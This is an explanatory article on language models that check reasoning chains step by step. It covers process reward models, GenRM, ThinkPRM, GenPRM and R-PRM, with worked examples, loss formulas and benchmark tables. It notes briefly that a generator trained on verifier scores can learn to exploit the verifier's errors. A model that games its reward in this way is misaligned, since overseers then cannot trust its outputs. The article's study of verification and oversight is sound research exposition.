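# Generative step verifiers: language models that check reasoning chains by writing critiques

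## What a step verifier is and what it can be used for

A step verifier is a program, now nearly always a language model, that judges whether each step of a worked solution is correct. The solution comes from another language model, called the generator, which writes out intermediate steps before answering a hard question in mathematics, science or programming. These steps are called the reasoning chain. Early step verifiers returned only a number for each step, whereas generative verifiers write a critique in ordinary language and then give a verdict.

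Take a small problem. A baker bakes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 40 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does the baker fill? A generator writes:

1. 6 × 12 = 72 rolls in total.
2. 72 − 40 = 28 rolls remain.
3. 28 ÷ 4 = 7, so the answer is 7 bags.

The subtraction in step 2 is wrong. There are 32 rolls left, which fill 8 bags. Comparing the final answer with the correct one shows only that the solution contains an error. Checking each step shows that step 1 is correct and the error is in step 2, which is much more useful to anyone who wants to fix the solution.

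Now suppose the generator makes a second mistake and writes 28 ÷ 4 = 8. The final answer is right, so a check of the answer alone accepts a solution with two errors. This happens often on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read model-written solutions that ended in the correct answer. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of the solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The generators were open models of 2024, far weaker than today's.

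Outcome supervision trains a model on whether its final answers are right, and process supervision trains it on the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two, using grade-school problems. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate people's written solutions. But when the final answer was right, the first model had still made a faulty step 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second. These two figures are rough, because raters often disagreed about what counted as a fault. They are also the ones that matter for safety, since anyone with an answer key can throw out wrong answers, while bad reasoning behind a right answer is much harder to catch.

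### Scoring steps, and where the labels come from

To build a scalar step scorer, researchers retrain a language model as a classifier. It takes in the problem and the solution and returns, at the end of each step, a number r between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step is correct. (Papers usually call this a discriminative process reward model.) Training requires a process label y for every step, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, summed over the steps t:

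L = −Σₜ [ yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ) ]

For a wrong step, y is 0, so only the second term remains. If the scorer gives the baker's step 2 a 0.9, the penalty is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. If it gives the step a 0.1, the penalty is only about 0.1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

The labels are the expensive part. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. The labellers mostly saw solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current scorer rated highly, because each of these had to contain a mistake the scorer had missed. They stopped labelling a solution at its first wrong step.

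In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled steps without human labellers. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a second model (the completer) finish it several times, and counted how many completions reached the known answer. The step's hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches that answer, and its soft label is the fraction of completions that do.

Suppose eight completions start from the wrong step "28 rolls remain". Seven divide by 4 and get 7, while one redoes the subtraction and gets the correct answer, 8. The soft label is 1/8, but the hard label is 1, so the wrong step enters the training data as a correct one. A correct step on a hard problem can also get a 0 because the completer cannot finish the solution. The procedure measures whether the completer can still reach the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct.

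Wang, Li and colleagues checked the hard labels against 160 grade-school maths steps they had labelled by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions per step, and accuracy fell with more completions because a wrong step had more chances to reach the right answer by luck. The method also takes a lot of computation. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics chips to label nearly a million steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes human labels as reliable, expensive and hard to scale.

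### Choosing among many solutions

The standard use of a verifier is best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions from the generator and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* with a verifier that ranked complete solutions. A verifier that scores each step needs a rule for combining the step scores into one score for the solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while Wang, Li and colleagues took the lowest. If the baker's three steps score 0.98, 0.30 and 0.90, the solution gets 0.26 by multiplying and 0.30 by taking the lowest.

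Self-consistency, the rival method, uses no verifier. The generator answers the same question many times, and the method returns the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school problems. If five attempts at the baker's problem give 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, self-consistency returns 7, while best-of-5 returns 8 if the verifier gives its top score to one of the last two attempts. Voting also requires answers that a program can match against one another, so in this form it can't be used to choose between two proofs.

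Self-consistency has been a hard baseline to beat. Lightman and colleagues beat it clearly with a scorer built on GPT-4. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, ahead of both voting and a scorer trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of samples. Math-Shepherd, by Wang, Li and colleagues, had a smaller lead on the same kind of problem, with 47.0% against 45.4% for voting when using their strongest generator. Two years later, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that none of their first scorers did better on average than a plain vote among eight solutions.

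A verifier's scores can also serve as rewards to train the generator. The verifier's mistakes matter more in this use, because the generator can learn to exploit them. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this as a reason not to use step scores alone as the reward.

### What a bare number leaves out

*Math-Shepherd* includes an example that shows the limits of a score without an explanation. The problem concerned a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by a fixed amount d, and the solution gave the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d. The scorer gave this step 0.53, which is lower than its scores for sound steps but would still pass a cut-off of 0.5. A reader can't tell from the score whether the arithmetic is wrong, the method is wrong, or the step is merely unusual. To find out, they have to redo the sum, which is the work the verifier was supposed to save. Nobody can contest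 the score either, because it comes without a reason to rebut.

A scalar step scorer also uses a fixed amount of computation, as Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reward Models That Think*. It scores all the steps in a single pass over the solution, which makes it fast. But it uses no more computation on a subtle step than on a trivial one, and running it again on the same solution returns the same scores.

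The simplest way to get a verifier that gives reasons is to prompt an ordinary language model, with no training for the task, to review a solution step by step. Zheng and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model trained to reason at length. One solution relied on the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). In its critique, the model tested the identity at 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and named the step as the first error. Anyone with a calculator can check in a few seconds whether this objection is correct.

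### Measuring whether a verifier finds errors

ProcessBench, built by Zheng and colleagues, has become the usual benchmark for step verifiers. It holds 3,400 solutions by twelve generators. For each one, the verifier must return the position of the first wrong step or declare that there is none. The task ends at the first error because it can be unclear whether later steps count as correct. In the baker's problem, step 3 correctly calculates 28 ÷ 4 = 7 but follows an earlier error, so it could reasonably be labelled either way. Expert annotators set the reference labels, and a solution was kept only if three of them, out of at most five, gave the same result. About 30% were removed. Some of those may well have been the hardest to judge, where an overseer would most want help.

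The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on correct solutions (a) and its accuracy on flawed ones (b), which is 2ab / (a + b). A verifier with 90% accuracy on correct solutions and 50% on flawed ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4, or about 64%, while the simple average is 70%. The harmonic mean is used because it stays close to the lower accuracy, so a verifier that approves every solution has an F1 of zero even though its simple average is 50%.

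In this example, the missing 10% are false rejections, or correct solutions that the verifier rejected. Some of the missing 50% are false acceptances, or flawed solutions that the verifier accepted. The rest are flawed solutions that it rejected while identifying the wrong step. F1 does not depend on the reasons a verifier gives.

Zhang and colleagues used both yardsticks on scorers that started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and differed in their training data:

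| Source of process labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Prompted model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The order reverses between the two tests. Human labels produced by far the best verifier for finding errors, with the least data, but the worst for selecting answers. The best-of-8 differences are too small to carry much weight, but a 16-point advantage in finding errors led to no gain in final answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-N counting only the final answer, so a scorer isn't penalized for accepting a solution that reached the right answer by luck. A strict scorer may even do worse because it rejects such solutions. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported that process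 labels were still particularly important on ProcessBench.

### Two uses, and what would count as evidence

Lightman and colleagues hoped that process supervision would improve both accuracy and safety. They argued that it rewards reasoning people have endorsed, which should keep that reasoning interpretable, and in their experiments it also performed better. But their argument was about the interpretability of the generator's reasoning chain, and their verifier produced only numbers. When verifiers began to write critiques, people had a second text to read, which raised the question of what the critiques were for.

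*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper on OpenAI's code-reviewing model CriticGPT, distinguishes two uses of critiques. Work on self-correction uses extra computation on critiques to improve a model's output, while work on scalable oversight leaves the model's ability unchanged and tries to make a human judge better at assessing its output. The same critique could serve either purpose, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

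Evidence for the first use would be that a generator gives more correct answers with a verifier than with self-consistency, for the same total computation. Leaving out the verifier's own computation would bias the comparison in its favour. If writing critiques helps, the generative verifier should also beat a scalar step scorer. This use doesn't require anyone to read the critiques.

Testing the second use requires human participants, or at least a process that people have good reason to trust. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) proposes a sensible test: people with a model's help should outperform both the model alone and themselves without it. On difficult multiple-choice questions, participants helped by an unreliable chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher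 than they did unaided. The results came from only eight people, and the assistant was not a step verifier.

The equivalent test for critiques would have people judge solutions with and without them. It should count both false acceptances and false rejections, since a fluent critique can lead a reader to reject a correct solution as well as a wrong one. It should also include a group that sees only the verdict. If that group judges equally well, the text of the critique has not helped readers beyond giving them the verdict. McAleese and colleagues would ideally also compare models trained on human judgments made with critiques against models trained on judgments made without them, but they considered this experiment too expensive to run.

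ProcessBench involves no human judge and does not use the verifier to improve final answers. A high score therefore leaves open whether a generative verifier's written critiques help people oversee AI or mainly make models more accurate when they are given more compute.

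## How a written check is turned into a score

Best-of-N needs one number per solution, but a critique is a passage of text. Many generative verifiers use the probability the model assigns to the word "yes" as the score, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). One example is GenRM (generative reward model), which Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Generative Verifiers*. Its simplest version only answers yes or no. A second version writes out a check before answering, and the full method averages the scores from many such checks.

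### The probability of one word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GenRM takes its score from these probabilities. The prompt contains the problem x, the solution y and the question q, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability that the next token is "Yes":

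direct score = p(Yes | x, y, q)

In training, the target token is "Yes" for a correct solution and "No" for a wrong one, so the penalty is −log p(Yes) or −log p(No). A trained verifier puts nearly all its probability on these two tokens, so p(No) is almost equal to 1 − p(Yes), and the penalty is almost the same as the binary cross-entropy used for scalar scorers. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the direct version only matched a scalar scorer or did slightly better.

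A common variant divides p(Yes) by the sum of p(Yes) and p(No). If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60, "No" has 0.20 and other tokens have the remaining 0.20, the score is 0.75. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) still uses this score as its main baseline for judges that can only be studied through their outputs.

A best-of-N method has to rank solutions, and using only the verdict would tie two solutions that both get a "Yes", even if the probabilities of "Yes" are 0.55 and 0.98. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the loss from using only the verdict with four models that judged pairs of responses. In 92 of 120 comparisons, averaging the possible judgments, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most likely one.

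*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to a scale of 20 levels, again weighting each level by its probability. GenRM's score is the two-level case, with "Yes" worth 1 and "No" worth 0. In one example, a judge limited to whole scores from 1 to 5 compared a correct and a flawed attempt at speeding up a database query. It tied them in 88 of 100 runs and preferred the correct one in the other 12. The 20-level weighted score never tied, ranking the correct attempt first in 77 runs and the flawed one first in 23. In this example, the finer score was better for choosing between the attempts, but it turned some ties into mistakes.

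### Writing the check first

GenRM's second version starts from the instruction "Let's verify step by step", written here as s. The model writes a check c, which the paper calls a rationale, and only then answers the question:

score with one rationale = p(Yes | x, y, s, c, q), with c sampled from p(· | x, y, s)

The score is still the probability of "Yes", but the model now computes it with the rationale in context. This lets the model write down an intermediate result and use it later, whereas the direct version has to do all the checking in the computation of a single token.

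The paper's main example is a word problem about streaming subscriptions. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he saves 20% by bundling them. How much does he save overall? The solution applies the discount to $10, as if the word "each" were missing, which gives $8 for the bundle, a total of $18 and an answer of $42. The two services actually cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34.

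The scalar scorer, which in these experiments returned one number for the whole solution, gave this wrong answer 0.999. GenRM's rationale marked the first two steps as correct and the $8 as incorrect, then recalculated the bundle's price as $16 and used it to reach $34. The averaged score was 0.0015. Readers can confirm the error by rereading the problem. Because the example was hand-picked, it doesn't show how often this happens.

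Writing a critique before scoring can also make the score worse. When Wang and colleagues had their judges write an explanation before scoring, the probabilities bunched together. For GPT-4o scoring single responses on one benchmark, the average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039. With probability-weighted scores, the judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. This doesn't contradict the GenRM results, because three of the four judges were general-purpose models rather than trained evaluators and most of the material was not mathematics. But it does show a weakness of relying on one rationale. Once a model has written that step 3 is wrong, it will almost certainly answer "No", so the score reflects little of any doubt about the objection.

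### Averaging over several rationales

The remedy is to sample K rationales for the same solution and average their scores:

averaged score = (1/K) Σₖ p(Yes | x, y, s, cₖ, q)

Zhang and colleagues score a solution by averaging probabilities across rationales, using 32 rationales per solution unless they state otherwise. They call this majority voting, although it doesn't count verdicts.

Suppose the verifier writes four rationales for the solution to the baker's problem that calculates 72 − 40 = 28 and answers 7 bags. Three of them redo the subtraction, find 32 and end with "Yes" probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03. The fourth skips the subtraction and ends with 0.94. The average is 1.04 / 4 = 0.26. Suppose a correct solution gets 0.96, 0.97, 0.95 and, from one rationale with a false objection, 0.12. Its average is 0.75, so best-of-N picks the correct solution. With one randomly chosen rationale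 for each solution, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of comparing 0.94 with 0.12 and picking the wrong one.

Averaging only helps with mistakes that differ from one rationale to the next. Kwok and colleagues note that averaging K rationales shrinks the variance of the score in proportion to 1/K but leaves its bias unchanged. If every rationale overlooks the word "each", the average of a thousand will be stable but still wrong. On pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, their verifier's accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with 16, and the gains shrank because the remaining errors on hard cases were correlated. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found the same pattern with proofs, where extra judgments improved selection only up to 32 per proof.

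In one of GenRM's examples, a solution to a competition problem simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. The rationale printed in the paper catches the error, but the averaged score is 0.438, so many of the other rationales must have led to a high probability of "Yes". GenRM still did better than the scalar scorer, which gave the solution 0.827, but a reader who saw only the printed rationale would expect a much lower score from GenRM.

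### One model that solves and checks

Because the verdict is an ordinary token, the same model can learn to write solutions and to check them. GenRM's training loss adds the two tasks together:

L = L(checks) + λ L(correct solutions)

Each L is the usual next-token loss, which sums −log p over the tokens the model should have written. The weight λ sets how much solution writing counts. Zhang and colleagues used 1/4 for grade-school mathematics and 1/3 for two word puzzles (sorting words alphabetically and joining their last letters). Verifiers trained with λ = 0 did worse on every task, but too much solution writing also hurt. Training on checks also made the model more likely to produce at least one correct solution in N attempts.

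A rationale may run to a few hundred tokens, while the verdict is only one, so the loss mostly trains the verifier to imitate rationales. A verifier trained on poor rationales will therefore learn to write poor ones.

### Where the training rationales come from

For the word puzzles, a program wrote perfect rationales by checking each letter or each neighbouring pair of words. No such program exists for math word problems, so Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write those rationales.

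A simple way to build a training set is to have a model check many solutions and keep the rationales whose final verdict is right. But there are only two possible verdicts, so a guess is right half the time. Suppose 40 out of 100 rationales establish whether the solution is correct, and the other 60 are empty talk followed by a guess. The filter keeps the 40 good ones and about 30 of the others, so about 43% of the training set is empty talk. The same filter works much better when a model is solving problems, because a guessed number is rarely right.

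Zhang and colleagues therefore showed the model writing the rationales a reference solution, another model-written solution that had reached the right answer. This makes finding an error more like comparing two solutions. In the streaming problem, a reference would show $16 where the faulty solution has $8. They still discarded rationales with the wrong verdict, and they removed the reference before training because the verifier won't have one when it is used. The trained verifier still follows the format of those rationales, with many lines headed "Expected Answer" that it fills in by working out the step itself.

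The final answers are also imperfect labels, because a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the program that compares answers can fail to recognize a correct one. To reduce the effect of these errors, Zhang and colleagues used a solution's rationales only if more than half of them agreed with the program. The training set drew on about 7,200 problems, with at most 16 correct and 16 wrong solutions for each.

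Reference solutions clearly improved the verifier, and so did training on several rationales per solution, perhaps because the rationales' errors partly cancel out. The method needs no human-written critiques or stronger model, since Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the rationales. It does need problems with known answers, which is a restriction for anyone who wants to check solutions to unsolved problems.

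### Results from 2024

The verifiers were Gemma models, small open models from Google with up to 9 billion parameters, and Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions. Gemini solved 73% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K with one attempt, and 93.4% when GenRM chose among 16 attempts. On 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, the share rose from 28% to 44.6% when GenRM chose among 32 attempts, although it had trained only on grade-school problems. Current models are far stronger on both kinds of problem without a verifier.

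GenRM with rationales beat a scalar scorer, self-consistency and a verifier trained on preferences between solutions. It also beat Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model than Gemma, prompted to judge with 32 rationales, so training evidently mattered as well as writing rationales.

However, GenRM's headline gains are relative to using no verifier. The mathematics sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, allow a fairer comparison. The verifiers had again trained only on grade-school problems.

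| Section | One attempt | Scalar scorer | GenRM with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The scalar scorer provides most of the improvement in every row. Written checks add another 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on the harder sections. On the MATH problems, GenRM matched the scalar scorer's best-of-32 result with about 5 solutions, 6.4 times fewer. That count leaves out the 32 rationales GenRM writes for each solution, so it doesn't show whether the extra checking is worth the compute.

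### Two other designs from the same year

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept the scalar output and put a critique in front of it. Their model writes a critique of a chatbot's response. A small added network, the reward head, then reads the model's internal state and returns a number. Training uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, with this loss:

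L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + λ L(critiques)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and σ converts their difference into a probability. A difference of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73 and a penalty of 0.31. The second term is the next-token loss again, which preserves the model's ability to write critiques.

The first critiques came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. After learning from those, the smaller model wrote its own critiques of the same responses, and the reward head was trained on these instead. Training the head on the original critiques lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 response pairs, by 5.60 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.03 points for the 70-billion one, because the critiques it scored in use differed from those it was trained on. The full method beat ordinary scalar reward models by 4.65 and 5.84 points,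 respectively.

Averaging over critiques helped much less here than in GenRM. It helped only on reasoning tasks, by at most 0.70 points, and the gain was consistent only for responses with one or two reasoning steps. Zhang and colleagues object that these critiques were not filtered for correctness, and they expect unfiltered critiques to check reasoning poorly. This may partly explain the difference, though the two methods also differ in their tasks and models.

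In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) used a method closer to GenRM and gave it the same name. Their model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, sees two responses and names the better one, with or without reasoning first. When they trained it only on rationales that led to the right verdict, its accuracy on held-out pairs was 67.4%, no better than the untrained model's 67.75%. Training it to prefer those rationales over ones that led to the wrong verdict raised accuracy to 73.9%.

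Two of the same researchers later saw the simple recipe fail again. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), it raised the accuracy of a short-story judge only from 60.0% to 60.7%, while reinforcement learning on the verdicts reached 83.2%. Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on fixed pairs, but the story-writing models trained on their verdicts reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not explain this difference.

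Mahan and colleagues also tested hints by telling the rationale writer which response was better and asking it to justify that choice. A model trained on these rationales did well on familiar data but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. They suspect that the rationales were too unlike what the model would have written itself. But GenRM was also trained on rationales that another model wrote with a hint, and it did well on harder problems. Perhaps the type of hint matters, since a reference solution like GenRM's helps the writer locate an error, while a bare verdict only indicates which response to defend. None of these papers tests that explanation.

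Mahan and colleagues' best evidence for written reasoning comes from unfamiliar material. After training on pairs from mathematics, coding and logic, the model that reasoned first scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning section, compared with 70.8% for the version that answered directly. On held-out pairs from the training source, the reasoning model scored lower, at 90.2% compared with about 94% for models that gave no reasons. GenRM's larger margins on the harder MMLU sections fit this pattern.

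### Step-by-step text, whole-solution labels

GenRM's mathematical rationales usually go through a solution one step at a time, but its training labels apply only to the whole solution. A rationale can therefore pass the filter with wrong remarks about individual steps, as long as its final verdict is right.

In one of the paper's examples, GenRM reaches the right verdict even though its rationale marks a correct step as incorrect. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question asks what percentage of the time she spent editing. The solution correctly adds 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12% instead of 20%. GenRM's rationale marks the addition as incorrect, redoes it and gets the same 7.5, then finds the real error in the next step.

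The false objection does no harm in best-of-N selection, because the solution is wrong and gets a low score. But a person using the rationale to repair the solution would waste time on a sound step. Zhang and colleagues did not train on step labels, but they suggested doing so to make generative verifiers more accurate.

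## Checking every step in writing

Two generative verifiers from 2025 were trained with a label for every step. ThinkPRM, by Khalifa and colleagues, needs very few human labels. GenPRM, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, uses none, and it writes and runs code as part of each check.

### ThinkPRM: a thousand written checks

Khalifa and colleagues started from PRM800K, a dataset of solutions whose steps people had labelled for Lightman and colleagues. They prompted QwQ-32B-Preview to critique each step, mark it correct or incorrect, and stop at the first incorrect one. They kept a check only if it followed the format, was at most 4,096 tokens long, and matched the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,100 step labels.

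A check of the baker's solution would pass this filter if it marked 6 × 12 = 72 as correct and 72 − 40 = 28 as wrong. GenRM's check of the songwriting problem would not pass, because it marked a correct addition as wrong before finding the real error.

The filter is much stricter on flawed solutions than on correct ones. If a flawed solution has nine steps, a model that is guessing must pick the step where the error begins, whereas on a correct solution it can pass by writing "this looks right" nine times. About half of the thousand solutions were correct, so some empty checks probably got through, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that spurious checks may remain.

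They then fine-tuned four open reasoning models (models that write at length before they answer) with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the largest took 4.5 hours on a single A100 chip. The verifier writes a check of every step in the solution. A program then appends the question "Is the solution correct?" and computes one score for the whole solution from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", much as in GenRM.

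Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with a scalar step scorer they trained from the same base model on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM, trained on about 1% of those labels, scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench. When they made ThinkPRM recheck its work on 200 olympiad-level problems by inserting phrases such as "Did I miss something?", its lead grew to 15 points.

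These F1 scores evidently measure the yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, rather than the position of an error as ProcessBench scores usually do. Random guessing gets 39.1 and 32.7 on the two parts of the benchmark that they used, which is far too high for guessing a position. They also took the scalar scorer's last step score as its score for the whole solution. This may have put the scorer at a disadvantage, because an early error need not show up in the last step's score. The result is good evidence that ThinkPRM can tell correct solutions from flawed ones with little training data, but weaker evidence that it names the right step.

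Khalifa and colleagues also compared their filter with a looser one. On all of PRM800K, their filter kept the 65,000 checks that agreed with the human labels on every step. A filter like GenRM's, which compares only the last verdict with the correctness of the final answer, kept 128,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on the smaller set guided beam search clearly better than one trained on the larger set. Beam search builds several solutions at once and keeps extending the partial ones that the verifier scores highest. The experiment did not measure whether the stricter filter also produced more accurate critiques.

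### GenPRM: analysis, code and a verdict

Zhao and colleagues took their labels from completions, as Math-Shepherd does. They used the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset and ran 32 to 128 completions per step, with more on harder problems. But instead of Math-Shepherd's hard label, they used what they call relative progress estimation:

Pₜ = Mₜ / Mₜ₋₁

Mₜ is the share of completions continuing from step t that reach the right answer, and Mₜ₋₁ is the same share for completions continuing from step t−1. Step t gets the label "correct" if Pₜ is at least 0.8.

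Suppose the chance of finishing correctly falls from 0.50 to 0.35 after a step. The ratio is 0.70, so the step is labeled "wrong". Its hard label would be "correct", since some completions still succeed. The rule also labels the baker's faulty subtraction "wrong". If seven of eight completions succeed before that step and one of eight after it, the ratio is 1/7, or about 0.14.

But the ratio measures both whether a step is correct and whether it helps. A valid step that leads to a dead end can also lower the chance from 0.50 to 0.35, and it gets the same label as a mistake. Zhao and colleagues intended this, since they want a positive step to be both correct and useful, but a person who reads "incorrect" will think the step contains an error.

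The estimates are also noisy. If the true chance stays at 0.50 and each estimate uses 64 completions, the ratio will fall below 0.8 by luck about one time in ten. A threshold of 1.0 would mislabel nearly half of such steps. This may be why the stricter threshold did worse. On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 72.3 with a threshold of 1.0 and 75.2 with a threshold of 0.8, a small improvement over the 73.2 it scored with hard labels.

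QwQ-32B, a later version of the model used for ThinkPRM, wrote the checks used for training. For each step, it wrote an analysis and then a short program to test the step. Zhao and colleagues ran the program and gave QwQ-32B the output. For the baker's second step, the program might calculate 72 − 40 and print 32. When the output contradicted the analysis, the model tended to reconsider until the two agreed. Finally, it identified the first wrong step or wrote that there was none.

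A consensus filter then compared the model's verdicts with the relative progress labels. Zhao and colleagues discarded any solution where the two disagreed on even one step, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. The two kinds of label go wrong for different reasons (a lucky completion, for example, or a misread step), so agreement between them is fairly good evidence that a step is labeled correctly. But the filter can't catch a step that both get wrong, and the discarded solutions probably include many of the subtle cases that a verifier most needs to learn.

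The resulting GenPRM models start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of open reasoning models. For each step of a new solution, GenPRM writes an analysis and code, reads the code's output, and answers Yes or No. It can repeat this several times and average the probabilities of "Yes". A step counts as wrong if the average is below 0.5. Under the usual ProcessBench scoring, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.2 with one check per step and 80.5 with eight. A scalar scorer ten times its size reached 78.3.

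### How much the writing contributes

GenPRM differs from older scorers in its starting model, its training data and its written checks. To separate these effects, Zhao and colleagues trained a verifier on the same 23,000 examples with the analysis and code removed, so that it answers Yes or No immediately. It scored 60.0, 15 points below GenPRM with one check per step and only slightly above the 56.5 of the scalar scorer trained on PRM800K. The data alone therefore account for little of GenPRM's lead.

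Most of the gain comes from the analysis. With eight checks per step, a model trained on analysis alone scored 78.8, compared with 69.6 for one trained on code alone and 80.5 for one trained on both. Running code checks the arithmetic, but many errors in word problems come from choosing the wrong thing to calculate.

This comparison probably flatters the written format, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill had already learned to reason at length before GenPRM's training began. Making such a model answer in one word wastes that ability. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5 instruction models, which are not specialised for long reasoning. They labelled steps by completions, mostly with a ratio like GenPRM's, and used reinforcement learning: the verifier gets a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Nobody supplies a model check to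 imitate. The ProcessBench scores were:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar scorer, supervised | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written reasoning, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Writing out the check added 12.6 points for the larger model but only 1.9 for the smaller one. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a written check draws on the model's existing reasoning ability, so a stronger model gains more from it. Reinforcement learning helped at both sizes, even without a written check.

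They also tried ThinkPRM's training method, in which a model learns to imitate checks that reached the right verdict. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 23.1 this way, slightly worse than the scalar scorer. The same kind of training worked very well for Khalifa and colleagues, even at that size, perhaps because their models could already reason at length and mainly had to learn the form of a check.

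StepWiser also shows that such training is sensitive to the balance of correct and wrong steps. Xiong and colleagues normally gave the verifier equal numbers of each. When they kept the original mix, in which 56.5% of steps were correct, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 60.5 to 47.9 because the verifier approved steps too often.

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two verifiers that share a starting model and human labels. The first is the scalar scorer that scored 56.5, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct trained on PRM800K. For the second, She and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, write analyses of PRM800K steps, kept those whose verdict matched the human label, and trained the same Qwen model on them. This verifier scored 65.2 when ten checks of each step were averaged. The larger model's analyses may explain some of the gain, although Llama itself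 scored only 57.4.

They then trained R-PRM on pairs of analyses of the same step, one with the right verdict (y⁺) and one with the wrong verdict (y⁻), using this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an analysis, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the model makes the analysis with the right verdict more likely relative to the other. The score rose to 70.4, and two more rounds brought it to 74.1 without any new human labels.

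One example asks for the smallest two-digit prime that does not give a prime when its digits are reversed. The answer is 19, because 91 = 7 × 13. The solution being checked notes that 19 is prime but moves on to 23 without reversing its digits. The scalar scorer gave the step about 23 a score of 0.86. R-PRM gave it 0.055 and wrote in its critique that the solution chose 23 without properly checking the smaller primes. A reader can use that critique to go back and test 19.

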